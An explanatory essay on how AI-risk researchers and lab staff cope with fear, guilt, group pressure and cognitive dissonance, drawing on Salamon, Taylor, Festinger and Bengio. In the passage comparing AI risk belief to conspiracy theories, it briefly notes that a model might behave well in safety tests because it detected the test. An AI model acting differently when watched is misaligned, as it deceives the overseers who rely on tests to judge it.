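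Temperament probably explains part of the difference between people who panic and people who feel nothing. Greenberg says he has always looked for what could go wrong and used to spoil his weekends with worry. When his team asked members of the general population how often they think about death, some said five times a day and others said less than once a year. Rodriguez, who interviews people about existential risks for a living, puts herself near the bottom of that range and says that death doesn't feel real to her. Yet she also describes relentless guilt about not working more, so someone can evidently be distressed about taking an evening off while feeling unmoved by the deaths of eight billion people.

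### The price of an evening off

A short calculation shows where such guilt can come from. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a researcher's career lasts 80,000 hours, which is 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years. Suppose also that it lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected benefit is:

8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200 lives

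80,000 hours ÷ 8,200 lives ≈ 10 hours per life

By these figures, a researcher who watches a three-hour film instead of working saves about 0.3 fewer lives, and one who takes a two-week holiday saves about eight fewer. Few people would knowingly give up a third of a stranger's life to watch a film. The calculation gives the same result every evening, however much the researcher has already done, so she never reaches a point where she has done enough.

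It is easy to forget that these lives are saved only "in expectation", which means as an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. In 999,999 cases out of a million, this career makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. Spread evenly over the career, that one remote chance becomes roughly one life saved per long working day, and it is then natural to picture a particular person who dies because the researcher went home.

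The calculation also treats every hour as equally valuable, although she would be adding hours when she is most tired. If three extra hours at the end of a long day achieved only a fifth as much as three fresh hours, they would add 36 minutes' worth of good work. If an evening off made her 10% more productive over the next eight hours, she would gain 48 minutes. Watching the film would then save slightly more lives than working.

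The difference can be much larger over a career. Three extra hours every weekday evening add up to 750 hours a year, or 7,500 over ten years. If the researcher then burns out and leaves the field with 30 years still to go, she loses 60,000 regular working hours. Even a modest risk of burnout could therefore outweigh the benefit of working late.

This argument is weaker for someone who expects the outcome to be settled within three years, because she doesn't have 30 years to protect. Working every evening would give her 2,250 extra hours. But if she gets only a fifth as much done in a tired hour as in a fresh one, those evenings amount to 450 hours, or about eleven weeks of normal work. A three-month collapse would cancel the gain. These figures are invented, and hers might be better or worse, but a sensible estimate has to include the effect of tiredness.

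Her other assumption, that her career cuts the risk by one in a million, is a guess. It is roughly right if the 1,100 or so people in full-time AI safety jobs together lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and contribute equally. Nobody knows whether they lower it by that much, and a different guess greatly changes how much the evening appears to matter.

| Assumed cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved by the career | Work needed per life | Cost of a three-hour evening |
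|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 820,000 | About 6 minutes | About 31 lives |
| One in a million | 8,200 | About 10 hours | About 0.3 of a life |
| One in a billion | 8.2 | Nearly 5 years | About 0.0003 of a life |

The effect could even be negative, because some safety research also makes models more useful. If that research adds more risk by speeding up a dangerous technology than it removes, the researcher would save lives by working less.

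Uncertainty about how many lives an hour of work is worth does not reliably relieve guilt, because the true figure could be higher or lower than the guess. The argument from tiredness works better because it only compares hours of work with other hours of work. Its conclusion is the same whether an hour is worth ten lives or a tiny fraction of one.

Remembering one's human limits excuses only the rest that makes later work better. It doesn't excuse a well-rested researcher who watches films just because she likes them. Rodriguez told Greenberg that remembering her limits had helped, but that she still felt guilty when she rested. Greenberg suggested that she treat guilt as a detector of wrongdoing and check whether she had done anything wrong. Few people would say that a colleague who could make a difference should feel guilty for working less than 80 hours a week, which is a reason to doubt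 that an 80-hour week is a moral standard.

### Whether fear should match the danger

Rodriguez argues that extinction may be an exception to the usual message that people with anxiety worry too much. She says she worries too much about plenty of everyday things, but that problems this big probably deserve more worry than they get. If the world is on fire, she adds, feeling calm may just mean that a person hasn't taken in the situation. Scope insensitivity gives her argument some support, because if people's feelings barely change when a problem becomes a hundred times larger, a researcher can't treat feeling calm as evidence that the danger is small.

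Cognitive behavioural therapy aims to change unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour. A patient who thinks a friend has stopped liking her, for example, might list the evidence for and against, and often she feels better afterwards. Greenberg thinks this exercise is useless for people who have already studied the evidence on AI and found it frightening.

Greenberg would rather ask which level of fear helps. He borrows a thought experiment from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients imagine a magic dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion, and decide where to set it. Burns had noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to reduce their fear to zero, which seemed wrong to them. Rodriguez had just admitted she was still drawn to the idea that fear should be in proportion to the facts.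 When Greenberg offered her the dial, she said she would turn her fear down a long way, though not to zero.

Whether calm is useful is a separate question from whether it is an accurate response to the danger. Terror might be an accurate response to the possible end of humanity and still ruin a person's work. Someone who thinks calm people have failed to understand the danger will not change her mind on hearing that calm is useful.

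Greenberg's point about grief is a better reply to her. A few days after someone they love has died, people can eat breakfast without thinking about the death and then feel overwhelmed by sadness in the afternoon. Nobody would say they had failed to understand the loss at breakfast. In the same way, a researcher can fully believe that AI might kill everyone and feel calm for most of the day. Her decisions about her job, her savings and whether to have children are better evidence of what she believes than how afraid she feels.

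No one can feel fear in proportion to this danger. If terror at her own death is close to the strongest fear a person can feel, she can't feel one eight billion times stronger. Even the most frightened person in the field feels far too little fear to match the stakes, so if being calm is wrong, it must be for some reason other than that mismatch.

Greenberg adds that earlier generations faced threats that seemed just as total. His grandfather feared that the Nazis would take over the world and went to fight them. In the early 1960s, many people had good reason to expect nuclear war. These examples show that some people can act well under such a threat, but they are a little too comforting. A soldier had orders to follow and a war that eventually ended, and families are more likely to tell stories about relatives who coped.

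The harder problem with the dial is deciding what fear should help with. A level that lets a capabilities researcher sleep well and meet her deadlines might be too low if the right decision is to stop building the system. A higher level might make her resign, which could be good for humanity and bad for her, or bad for both if she was doing useful safety work. Wanting to protect her salary and comfortable life also gives her a motive to conclude that a low setting is the helpful one.

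## How high stakes can distort judgement

A researcher can be right that AI might kill everyone and still draw bad conclusions about how to live and work. The fullest descriptions of how this happens come from Berkeley, California, where a "rationalist" community tries to improve human reasoning and has long worried about AI. Most concern MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), whose workshops on clear thinking led a fair number of participants into AI safety careers.

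### How the reasoning goes wrong

In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), Anna Salamon compares coming to take AI seriously to losing a childhood religion. She ran CFAR and had talked with a few hundred people over 12 years as they came to take AI seriously. Most religious people and most atheists think it is worth getting out of bed in the morning and fine to care about their friends. But someone who has just lost her faith may doubt both for a while, because her reasons for them had always involved God. She has to work out which of her beliefs still hold and find new reasons for them. Salamon guesses that taking AI seriously is often even more disruptive.

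People's ordinary commitments weaken first. Salamon gives the example of a person who used to buy hot cocoa from time to time and now wonders whether buying one means not caring about the world. Another goes to the beach because rest is on a to-do list as a way to prevent burnout, and finds the friends' conversation meaningless because it has nothing to do with what will happen to everyone. Others stop learning mathematics for pleasure or lose interest in a partner's work. These people weigh small choices against the future of humanity, when the real choice is, for example, between a cocoa and whatever else a few dollars would buy.

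When researchers believe everyone's life is at stake, doubt can start to feel like betrayal. A colleague who argues that the danger is remote seems to be slowing down the work of preventing it. A researcher may also distrust her own doubts. She would love to learn that the danger is small, so any argument that it is small looks to her like an excuse.

People who are taught to think about AI can lose their usual protection against bad ideas, which Salamon calls the epistemic immune system. They arrive at a workshop with habits that keep out nonsense. They say "I don't know" when they lack solid evidence, they find some groups distasteful without being able to say why, and they want several different things from life without a theory that justifies them all. These habits also make it hard to think about AI, so a teacher who wants to help with that will tend to weaken them. Salamon believes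 CFAR sometimes did this, and that it left people less able to spot certain false claims later.

Salamon describes this as a "reality-masking" puzzle, meaning a kind of trial and error that teaches people to hide part of the world from themselves. After some months as a mathematics tutor, she noticed that she had unconsciously learned to get students to act as if they understood her. A child whittling a stick gets the opposite training, since she can see from the wood whether she has cut it well. Salamon thought the masking around CFAR was significant but not overwhelming. Her account is more believable because she was criticising her own organisation, though she gives no figures.

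Someone who no longer trusts her own reactions, and whose old friends don't take the danger seriously, has only her new group to consult. Salamon gives the example of a newcomer who decides that, because AI risk is so important, someone at MIRI must know more than she does about her own career. Asking several members may not help much if they all learned from the same few people, because their agreement is then little better evidence than one member's opinion.

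Extreme acts can then begin to look justified, because almost any cost is small compared with eight billion lives. Salamon has heard people ask whether doing what is expedient matters more than honesty when the stakes are so vast. She replies that honesty has many benefits, and that many of them matter more when the stakes are high. An invented example shows why. Suppose a campaigner believes that lying about a test result would alarm politicians and cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose there is also a one in five chance that somebody exposes the lie, which would discredit later warnings and raise the risk by a full point. On average, the lie changes the risk by:

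−0.1 + (0.2 × 1) = +0.1 percentage points

The lie makes extinction more likely. Multiplying the result by eight billion lives increases the benefit and the harm by the same factor, so she can't use the size of the stakes to decide whether to lie. With other figures, the lie's benefit would exceed its harm, but a person who badly wants to act is likely to underestimate her chance of being caught. That is a good reason to follow a rule against lying instead of redoing the calculation each time.

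### Emergencies that last for years

Several people told Salamon (2022) that they had put parts of normal life on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, she says that whether this makes sense depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to skip sleep, but someone with a year should probably go to bed as usual. She regards skipping sleep or meals, giving up exercise, running up credit card debt and calling in favours as borrowing from the future.

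Her answer also depends on whether anyone knows what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows she needs money, so long hours in a mind-numbing job may be worth it. Someone who doesn't know what would help should hold on to her health, friendships and broad knowledge, because she can't tell which she will need.

In 2022, Salamon thought the most dangerous period could be a couple of years away or more than thirty. She also thought nobody had an accurate picture of how to make AI safe, and this mattered more to her than the timing. She suspected that most people who were burning themselves out on one particular plan might contribute at least as much by building up general abilities, even over five years. She had seen people exhaust themselves in more or less random machine learning internships because they thought AI risk required it.

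This advice suits a newcomer better than a government tester who has a few weeks to examine a model before its release. The tester knows her task and her deadline, so long days may be sensible. But more models will follow, and a series of short emergencies can turn into a long one without anyone deciding that it should. Salamon also accepts that some people who overwork have a better plan than most, though she has doubts even about them. She finds it hardest to justify her view that people should not postpone love and children because of AI. She worries, partly from personal experience, that people who set aside their deepest goals find it harder to care about anything.

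An emergency can also do a person good. Salamon mentions a friend with cancer who came to see more clearly what mattered in life, and she suspects that some people are drawn to AI risk because they hope for a similar wake-up call. She suggests judging whether it worked by how they live afterwards. If it did, they exercise, see their friends now instead of later, and try research that might surprise them. If they are instead sacrificing the long term for the short term, they may rely on stimulants, live in a house nobody would want to live in, and say they have no time to read a textbook.

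A reader who later reviewed the essay realised that emergencies had appealed to them because every move in a fire is forced, so nobody has to make awkward choices or take responsibility for the rest of life. The reader also noticed that calling something an emergency is an effective way to get other people's time and attention, and concluded that real emergencies must be much rarer than announced ones. A person who feels relieved when someone declares an emergency may therefore want to check whether it is real.

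### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor chose MIRI over a better-paid job at Google and was a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes a workplace where several of these distortions occurred together. In 2017, she writes, MIRI's leaders and others came to believe that AGI was much closer than they had thought, and a prominent researcher was telling people it would arrive in 5 to 15 years. MIRI became so secretive that researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on. They had to go through an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

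Taylor expected AGI to take longer. She says people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when it would arrive, because open discussion among rationalists would supposedly bring it sooner and make it more dangerous. Someone in the community told her that disagreeing meant she thought she was a better judge than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker. She adds that Yudkowsky would reject that reasoning.

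She also describes what she calls rarity narratives, in which a group sees itself as almost uniquely able to do something vital. People around her said MIRI had a chance because its researchers were "actually trying" and others were not. Taylor gradually came to feel that solving the problem was her job in particular. Most of her social life was inside the community, and she grew distant from old friends and relatives who didn't understand why the work mattered so much.

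In October 2017 she had a breakdown and went into hospital, believing she had done enormous harm to the world. She asks whether this was surprising after people had encouraged her for more than a year to take seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy everything. Yet she does not regret going to MIRI. She thinks many ordinary companies also damage their employees' mental health, and she objects to treating the word "cult" as an explanation.

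Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but had misunderstood some conversations. She had written that he often said "we" must carry out a particular plan to save the world. He answered that the plan was only his best concrete idea so far, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity. Other readers pointed out that keeping secrets from colleagues is normal in military and some government work. A former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group, had inspired Taylor to write. Several readers rejected her comparison with Leverage and said that Leverage had treated people far worse.

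The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a different cause in a comment on Taylor's essay. He wrote that she and most of the others who had breakdowns in those years had links to a circle around an outside critic of MIRI and CFAR, and that this circle encouraged both drug use and deep distrust of institutions. The critic disputed this. After talking to him, Alexander corrected his comment to say that the breakdowns had occurred in one part of the social network, and that the critic might not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that the critic had unwittingly supplied some of the ideas.

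Taylor (2021) replied in *Occupational Infohazards*, two months after her first essay, that she had used psychedelic drugs before she talked much with the critic and had already felt that people around her were behaving harmfully. She attributed only a small part of her breakdown to him. Two other people with similar experiences said he was not the main cause of theirs, although a third named a fixation on him as a trigger. Taylor put more weight on MIRI's secrecy and the content of the work. Her job included thinking about AI strategy, which she thought required taking seriously the possibility that a future AI might torture vast numbers of people. Someone who had been in those conversations remembered the subject coming up mainly when others raised it.

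Her first essay had a score of more than 200 in readers' votes before Alexander commented. By the time she replied, it had fallen to 61 and his comment was at 382. Many readers evidently preferred his explanation, although few could have known what had happened.

Drugs, lost sleep, secrecy, a quarrel with the leadership and frightening ideas could all have contributed to Taylor's problems, and one person's history can't show how much each mattered. Taylor argues that either her problems were typical of professional work or MIRI was unusually bad for its staff. One reader objected that her problems might have come from something other than her job. But her account identifies a difficulty with secrecy that would exist even if nobody had become ill. Researchers couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary because the information they needed was also secret, so they had to trust the people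 who had imposed it.

The Zizians, a breakaway group with radical views on veganism, gender and AI, have a far more violent history, and *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) links them to six deaths. In November 2026 the alleged leader was preparing to defend herself on a federal gun charge and faced no charge over the killings, while prosecutors had charged a second member in June over her parents' deaths, according to Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*. A third had pleaded not guilty to murder in Vermont, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. These few people held several radical beliefs at once and had fallen out with the community they came from, so their case is weak evidence of how one of those beliefs affects a whole field of people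 who hold it and hurt nobody.

### The comparison with conspiracy theories and religion

Some critics think the belief in AGI is itself the distortion. They compare it with a conspiracy theory, because believers think they know a terrible truth that the public ignores, and can dismiss experts who disagree as ignorant or compromised. Believers can even treat evidence against the theory as support for it, for example by saying that a model behaved well in a safety test because it detected the test. Other critics compare the belief with a religion that promises either doom or paradise and gives a small group the task of deciding which. Taylor recalls that when she joined MIRI in 2015, people already worried that it was a cult, because it claimed that the world's future depended on a small number of people, many of them at MIRI.

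Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the idea of having special knowledge about the fate of the world is incredibly attractive, and that it draws people in many other fields too. Such a belief can give life meaning and connect a person with others who share it. Rodriguez admitted that she had felt the same early excitement as the therapists' clients. She found it a little awkward that she had enjoyed the ideas almost like a good science fiction novel.

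But a belief can be rewarding and still be true. A doctor who is first to recognise a new disease also has special knowledge and an important task, and the disease is real. The rewards do, however, make other people's belief weaker evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, then meets an intelligent person who believes it. If 80% of such people would believe the claim if it were true and 20% if it were false, the meeting should raise her estimate to about 31%. If the belief is so appealing that 60% would hold it even if it were false, her estimate should rise only to about 13%.

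If people enjoy believing that AI might end humanity, their agreement is weaker evidence for the belief. But their enjoyment doesn't make the belief less likely than it seemed before their agreement was counted. To justify a lower probability than that, a critic has to find fault with the arguments. Disbelief has rewards too, including a good night's sleep and, for some people, a well-paid job building the technology without guilt.

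The comparisons are also loose. Conspiracy theories usually depend on a hidden plot, whereas the companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI, and many leading scientists have signed warnings. The objection about safety tests is harder to dismiss, because a theory that counts both good and bad behaviour as a sign of danger predicts nothing. That objection is somewhat weaker when testers can measure how often a model recognises a test, as they did with Astra. The people Salamon met seemed to be going through something more like losing a religious faith than finding one. They had become less sure of how to live, even doubting whether they could buy cocoa, whereas new converts usually become surer.

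### Telling distortion from an unusual but correct view

Some strange beliefs turn out to be correct, so holding one is a poor sign of bad judgement. Better signs are how a person came to the belief and what she would do if it were wrong. One check is whether she can name a result that would lower her estimate of the danger, and whether her estimate ever does go down. Taylor remembers someone who noticed that his forecasts for AGI kept getting earlier, and decided to make the whole shift at once. This can be good reasoning, because a forecaster who says 2040 and fully expects to say 2035 next year already has reason to say 2035. Whether it was in his case depends on whether he had seen new evidence or had only heard the same researcher's opinion from several friends.

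Taylor suggests a way for members to test claims that their group or its leader is uniquely insightful. They can compare the leader's published work with what they have learned elsewhere, follow the citations to see where the ideas came from, and read some of the great philosophers the group ignores. This gives them a rough sense of how much of their understanding comes from the group. Taylor doesn't think every such claim is false, and she considers her own current work rare and important.

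How a group treats dissent can also show whether high stakes have distorted its judgement. Members should be able to say that AGI is decades away without being accused of endangering the world, and to keep friends who have no opinion on the subject. Secrecy makes a group harder to judge, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, for example, has good reasons to keep some of its methods private. The more a plan requires deception or does irreversible harm, the more important it is for people outside the group to examine it first. Delaying a sound plan is a drawback, but outside review is the only protection for someone who is certain and mistaken.

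These checks assess the quality of reasoning, but people can reason badly and still be right. The forecast that upset MIRI in 2017 put AGI between 2022 and 2032. In October 2026 that period still had years left, and some researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI had already arrived. The people who pressed Taylor to accept the forecast may prove right about the date. If her account of the pressure is accurate, they were still wrong to treat her doubts as a danger to the world.

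## Cognitive dissonance in people who build what they fear

A capabilities researcher who thinks AGI might kill everyone holds a belief that seems to conflict with their job. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a conflict cognitive dissonance, and expect people to relieve it by changing whatever is easiest to change. If this happens in the labs, some employees may have talked themselves out of their fears, and others may have rationalized staying. However, several of the studies that made the theory famous have held up badly.

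### What the theory claims

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, the psychologist Leon Festinger (1962) compares dissonance to hunger because both push a person to relieve them. Two things a person knows are dissonant if one would lead her to expect the opposite of the other. Festinger's example is a man who stands in the rain without getting wet. Similarly, a stranger who knew only that a researcher feared AGI would not expect her to be building it.

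Whether a researcher who fears the AI she helps build feels a conflict depends on what she expects of herself. If she thinks that people who understand a danger ought to work close to it, as firefighters do, her belief and her job fit together well. A colleague who does not care whether humanity survives has no conflict either.

The conflict is stronger when the things that clash matter more to her, and weaker when she has good reasons for what she is doing. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, suggest that its strength depends on this fraction:

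D ÷ (D + C)

D stands for everything she knows that counts against her action, and C for everything that supports it. Suppose, with invented weights, that the danger of extinction counts for 8 and the knowledge that she could easily find other work counts for 2, so that D is 10. Her salary, her friends at the lab and her interest in the problems add up to a C of 10, so the fraction is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If she comes to believe that her presence makes the lab more careful, and gives this a weight of 10, the fraction falls to 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33. If she instead decides that extinction is unlikely, and lowers its weight from 8 to 3, the fraction falls to 5 ÷ 15, which is also about 0.33.

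Nobody can measure such weights in a real person, but the example shows why dissonance could matter to people outside the lab. Both changes bring her the same relief, though only the second alters her estimate of the danger, and politicians and journalists may later ask her for that estimate.

Someone who fears the AI she is building could change her belief by deciding that extinction is unlikely, that AGI is many decades away, or that the people who warn about it have read too much science fiction. She could change her behaviour by resigning or moving to a safety team, but she could lose money, status and friends. Adding a justification lets her keep both the job and the fear. She might read about the diseases AI could cure, or tell herself that a less careful company would otherwise build AGI first.

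She could also play down the importance of the conflict. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Motive to Maintain a Consistent Self* calls this trivialising. She would still think the danger is real, but tell herself that nearly every job does some harm and that nobody lives entirely by their principles. This is harder when the possible harm is human extinction than when it is, say, the emissions from flying to a climate conference.

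None of these methods is certain to work. Festinger points out that a hungry person can usually find food, but a person with dissonance may be unable to change either her opinion or her behaviour, so the discomfort can last a long time. Some of the guilt and anxiety that people in the field report could be dissonance of this kind. But the theory is hard to test on lab employees, because it can explain a calm researcher as someone who has resolved her dissonance and a miserable one as someone who has failed to.

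### How well the theory has held up

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the theory on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, then another half hour giving pegs quarter turns. The experimenter claimed his usual assistant was away, and offered some students either $1 or $20 (more than $200 in today's money) to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. The "next participant" was a young woman who worked for the researchers. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what anyone had been paid asked each student how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

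Students who had told no lie rated their enjoyment of the peg task at −0.45 on average. Those paid $20 to lie rated it −0.05, and those paid $1 rated it +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that $20 was reason enough to lie, while the students paid $1 had to make sense of the lie another way and decided that they had somewhat enjoyed the task.

Each group had only 20 students after the researchers discarded 11 others. Some had guessed the purpose of the experiment, others had refused the money or told the woman the truth, and one had demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. Seven were from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Leaving out the students who resisted most may have made the $1 group look more persuaded than it was.

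Festinger's theory implies that a huge salary should reduce the pressure on AI lab employees to believe whatever suits the company, although people often assume the opposite. An employee who can tell herself that she does the work for the money has less need to change her mind about the danger. A fellow who does similar work on a small stipend would be under more pressure to decide that it was harmless.

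The largest test of the theory gives little support to this part of it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries and included 3,822 of them in the main analysis. They used a later version of the experiment, which varies how free people feel to refuse instead of how much they are paid. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university. The experimenter told one group to begin and reminded the other that they could decline. A third group, also free to decline, wrote about other policies.

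The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their opinion more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they write. Students who were reminded that they were free to refuse did feel freer, but it made no difference to their opinions. On a nine-point scale of support for the fee increase, they averaged 2.60, and students who were simply told to write averaged 2.66. The group that wrote about other policies averaged 2.14. Arguing for higher fees therefore raised students' support by about half a point, though most of them still disliked the idea.

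The study that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model had only ten people in each group and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which would be enormous for social psychology. In their own study, the difference between arguing for higher fees and writing about something else was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Students who argued against their own views also reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted while writing. If they had changed their opinions to relieve that discomfort, the discomfort should help explain the change. It did not, and the students who felt worst ended up less favourable to higher fees than the others. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they did not design the study to test it. A simpler explanation for the change is that students who spend a few minutes thinking up arguments for something find some of them fairly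 persuasive.

Other psychologists criticised the replication, and its authors defended it. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) describes small samples and a lack of open research practices as widespread problems in earlier dissonance research. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, another response, looks for evidence outside psychology, in studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. It summarises the replication as having found no evidence for the effect, which is right about free choice but leaves out the small shift among students who argued against their own views.

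The most famous story about dissonance is less well supported than the experiments. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger and two colleagues joined the group undercover. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) claimed that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers became more convinced and started looking for converts.

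Kelly (2025) uses newly opened archives in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* to argue that this account is false and that the psychologists knew it. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and afterwards Martin took back her prophecy and the group broke up. The researchers had also interfered, for example by making up psychic messages, and one later admitted that he had "precipitated" the events at the climax of the book. Kelly adds that later studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses generally found that failed predictions made believers less keen to spread the word.

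Kelly is an independent scholar and his paper is recent, so other historians may dispute parts of it. But critics of AI safety should be wary of using the flying saucer story to predict that people who expect doom will keep believing in it whatever happens. If forecasts of AGI fail, many of those people may lose interest.

The experiments still support the claim that people feel uneasy when they argue against their own views, and that their opinions move slightly towards what they have argued. It is much less clear that the unease causes this shift, or that being free to refuse and being paid little strengthen it. An engineer who writes a cheerful announcement for a new model may therefore come to believe it a little more, whether or not writing it made her uneasy. Experiments that last an hour can't show whether hundreds of such announcements over a career would change her mind completely,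 or whether the effect of each would wear off within days.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio's 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* is the fullest account of this conflict by a leading AI scientist. He began research in 1986 and for most of his career thought of it as pure science, too far from human abilities to threaten anyone. By the end of 2019 he had read a draft of the book *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people might lose control of machines more intelligent than they are. Bengio understood the argument but did not absorb what it meant for his own career. He kept feeling good about his work while, in his words, "looking the other way".

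He had arguments for doing so. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. Society would enjoy many benefits long before any danger arose, and nobody could design safety measures for machines that did not yet exist. He was glad that others studied AI safety, and he carried on trying to give neural networks the ability to reason.

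When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes, and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 was then noticeably better at reasoning, probably without a fundamental change in design. Bengio had also spent more than two years on a method he thought might supply what such systems still lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter calling for caution over systems more powerful than GPT-4.

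Yoshua Bengio told TIME it was as if someone had informed him that he had been building "a bomb that's going to kill everyone". The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio denies having said that. He had been trying to explain that coming to see his work this way was emotionally hard for someone who had built his identity around doing something useful. He often thought of his 20-month-old grandson, and on some days he wished he could push the subject out of his mind.

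Bengio thinks many colleagues resist accepting the danger of AI for the same reason he did. Most of them want to see themselves as good people doing valuable work, and this self-image gives them energy for it. Accepting the danger would mean considering that they may have contributed to something terrible, so they are drawn to reassuring arguments. He thinks he and his own side can be biased too, and he asks both people who are certain of doom and people who dismiss it as science fiction to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

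Bengio's story doesn't fit dissonance theory neatly. In Festinger's examples, people who can't take back an action tend to think better of it afterward. Bengio couldn't undo more than 35 years of research, but his opinion of it got worse. His earlier calm may not have been self-deception either, since many well-informed people before ChatGPT thought human-level AI was far away, and he changed his mind within months of seeing strong evidence. The period after he read Russell looks most like dissonance, because he accepted an argument without asking what it meant for him.

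He was also unusually well placed to change course. TIME describes him as an academic at heart who was never tempted by industry's higher salaries. As a professor, he could turn to safety research without giving up his post, whereas an engineer at a lab might have to find a new employer.

In 2023 Bengio told TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity". In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI which explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic because he now believed a technical solution was possible. He may well be right, and he presumably knows more about the method than almost anyone else. But his hope rests largely on a project he founded, and he had warned in 2023 that researchers are prone to self-serving bias.

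### The reasons lab staff give

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, told Qureshi in a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours that she had talked off the record with researchers at the frontier labs for about an hour each. She asked them what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them had no idea. They told her that it was a scary time and that there would not be many jobs left.

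People who had persuaded themselves that their work is harmless would not talk this way. They were admitting to mass unemployment, which is easier to live with than extinction, and they could speak freely because Sun would not name them. Still, their answers suggest that many lab employees deal with the conflict by finding reasons to continue, while their view of the danger stays largely the same.

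Sun heard several such reasons. Some researchers are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. Others think the technology is coming whatever anyone decides. Some want to secure their own future because they fear that people without money or position when AI takes over most work will fall into a "permanent underclass". A smaller number would not mind a world run by AI, or would even prefer one. One man at a conference told Sun he worried more about "the monkeys", meaning people, still being in charge.

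Sun does not think this last view is common in the labs. One published list of motives also includes the belief that AGI is worth building even if it causes human extinction. A reader of the list claimed, without giving figures, that a significant minority of AI researchers agree. Another reader pointed out that AI research is a broad field. Someone who designs statistical software may attend the same conferences as people building AGI without having any conflict to reconcile.

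Safety researchers often give the further reason that their own work lowers the risk. The table shows how each reason could ease the conflict and what would count against it.

| Reason for continuing | How it eases the conflict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do great good | Sets a benefit against the danger | Slower or narrower systems could bring most of the same benefit |
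| AI is coming anyway | Makes her own part seem small | Individual researchers noticeably change the pace |
| My work makes AI safer | Makes the job a response to the danger | The lab ignores her findings, or uses them mainly to release models sooner |
| I need to secure my own future | Gives her a private motive | Money is no help if everyone dies |
| AI could be a worthy successor | Makes extinction seem less of a loss | She would not accept this on behalf of her own children |

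Determinism is close to what Vaidis and colleagues call denial of responsibility, which psychologists have studied as another way of reducing dissonance. The argument that "someone else would build it" can be comforting whether or not it is valid. The wish to escape the underclass is different because it doesn't depend on the work being good for anyone else. Like the $20 in Festinger's experiment, it explains why she does the work, so she can still think the work is dangerous.

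Social pressure may matter as much as any private conflict. Sun says "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where people use it for pessimists who would supposedly have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. She thinks the label steers impressionable young people away from safety work, although technical safety research has suffered less because pioneers such as Hinton have spoken up for it. A new employee may stop mentioning extinction to fit in, without having changed her mind.

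Sun spoke to friends, acquaintances and strangers and doesn't say how many gave each reason, so her reporting can't show how common each one is.

### Telling judgement from justification

A comforting reason for staying at an AI lab can also be sound. If a safety researcher finds a fault in a model before release and the lab fixes it, she will feel better about working there and will also have evidence that her work does some good.

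Festinger describes an experiment by Jon Jecker in which teenage girls rated 12 hit records, then chose one of two they had rated near the middle as a gift. All of them knew they had a slight chance of getting both. Girls who received only the record they chose then rated it higher, relative to the one they gave up, than they had before. Girls who received both, or who were still waiting to find out, showed no such change. Since every girl had made a choice, the change seems to have come from being stuck with the result.

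Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI labs by asking applicants to estimate the risk of extinction before the interviews, after accepting an offer but before starting work, and then every few months. Suppose, with invented figures, that the applicants' average estimate starts at 20%. If it drops to 15% before the first day among those who accept an offer, but stays at 20% among those who narrowly miss out, the fall looks like self-justification, because the successful applicants have committed themselves but have seen nothing new inside the lab.

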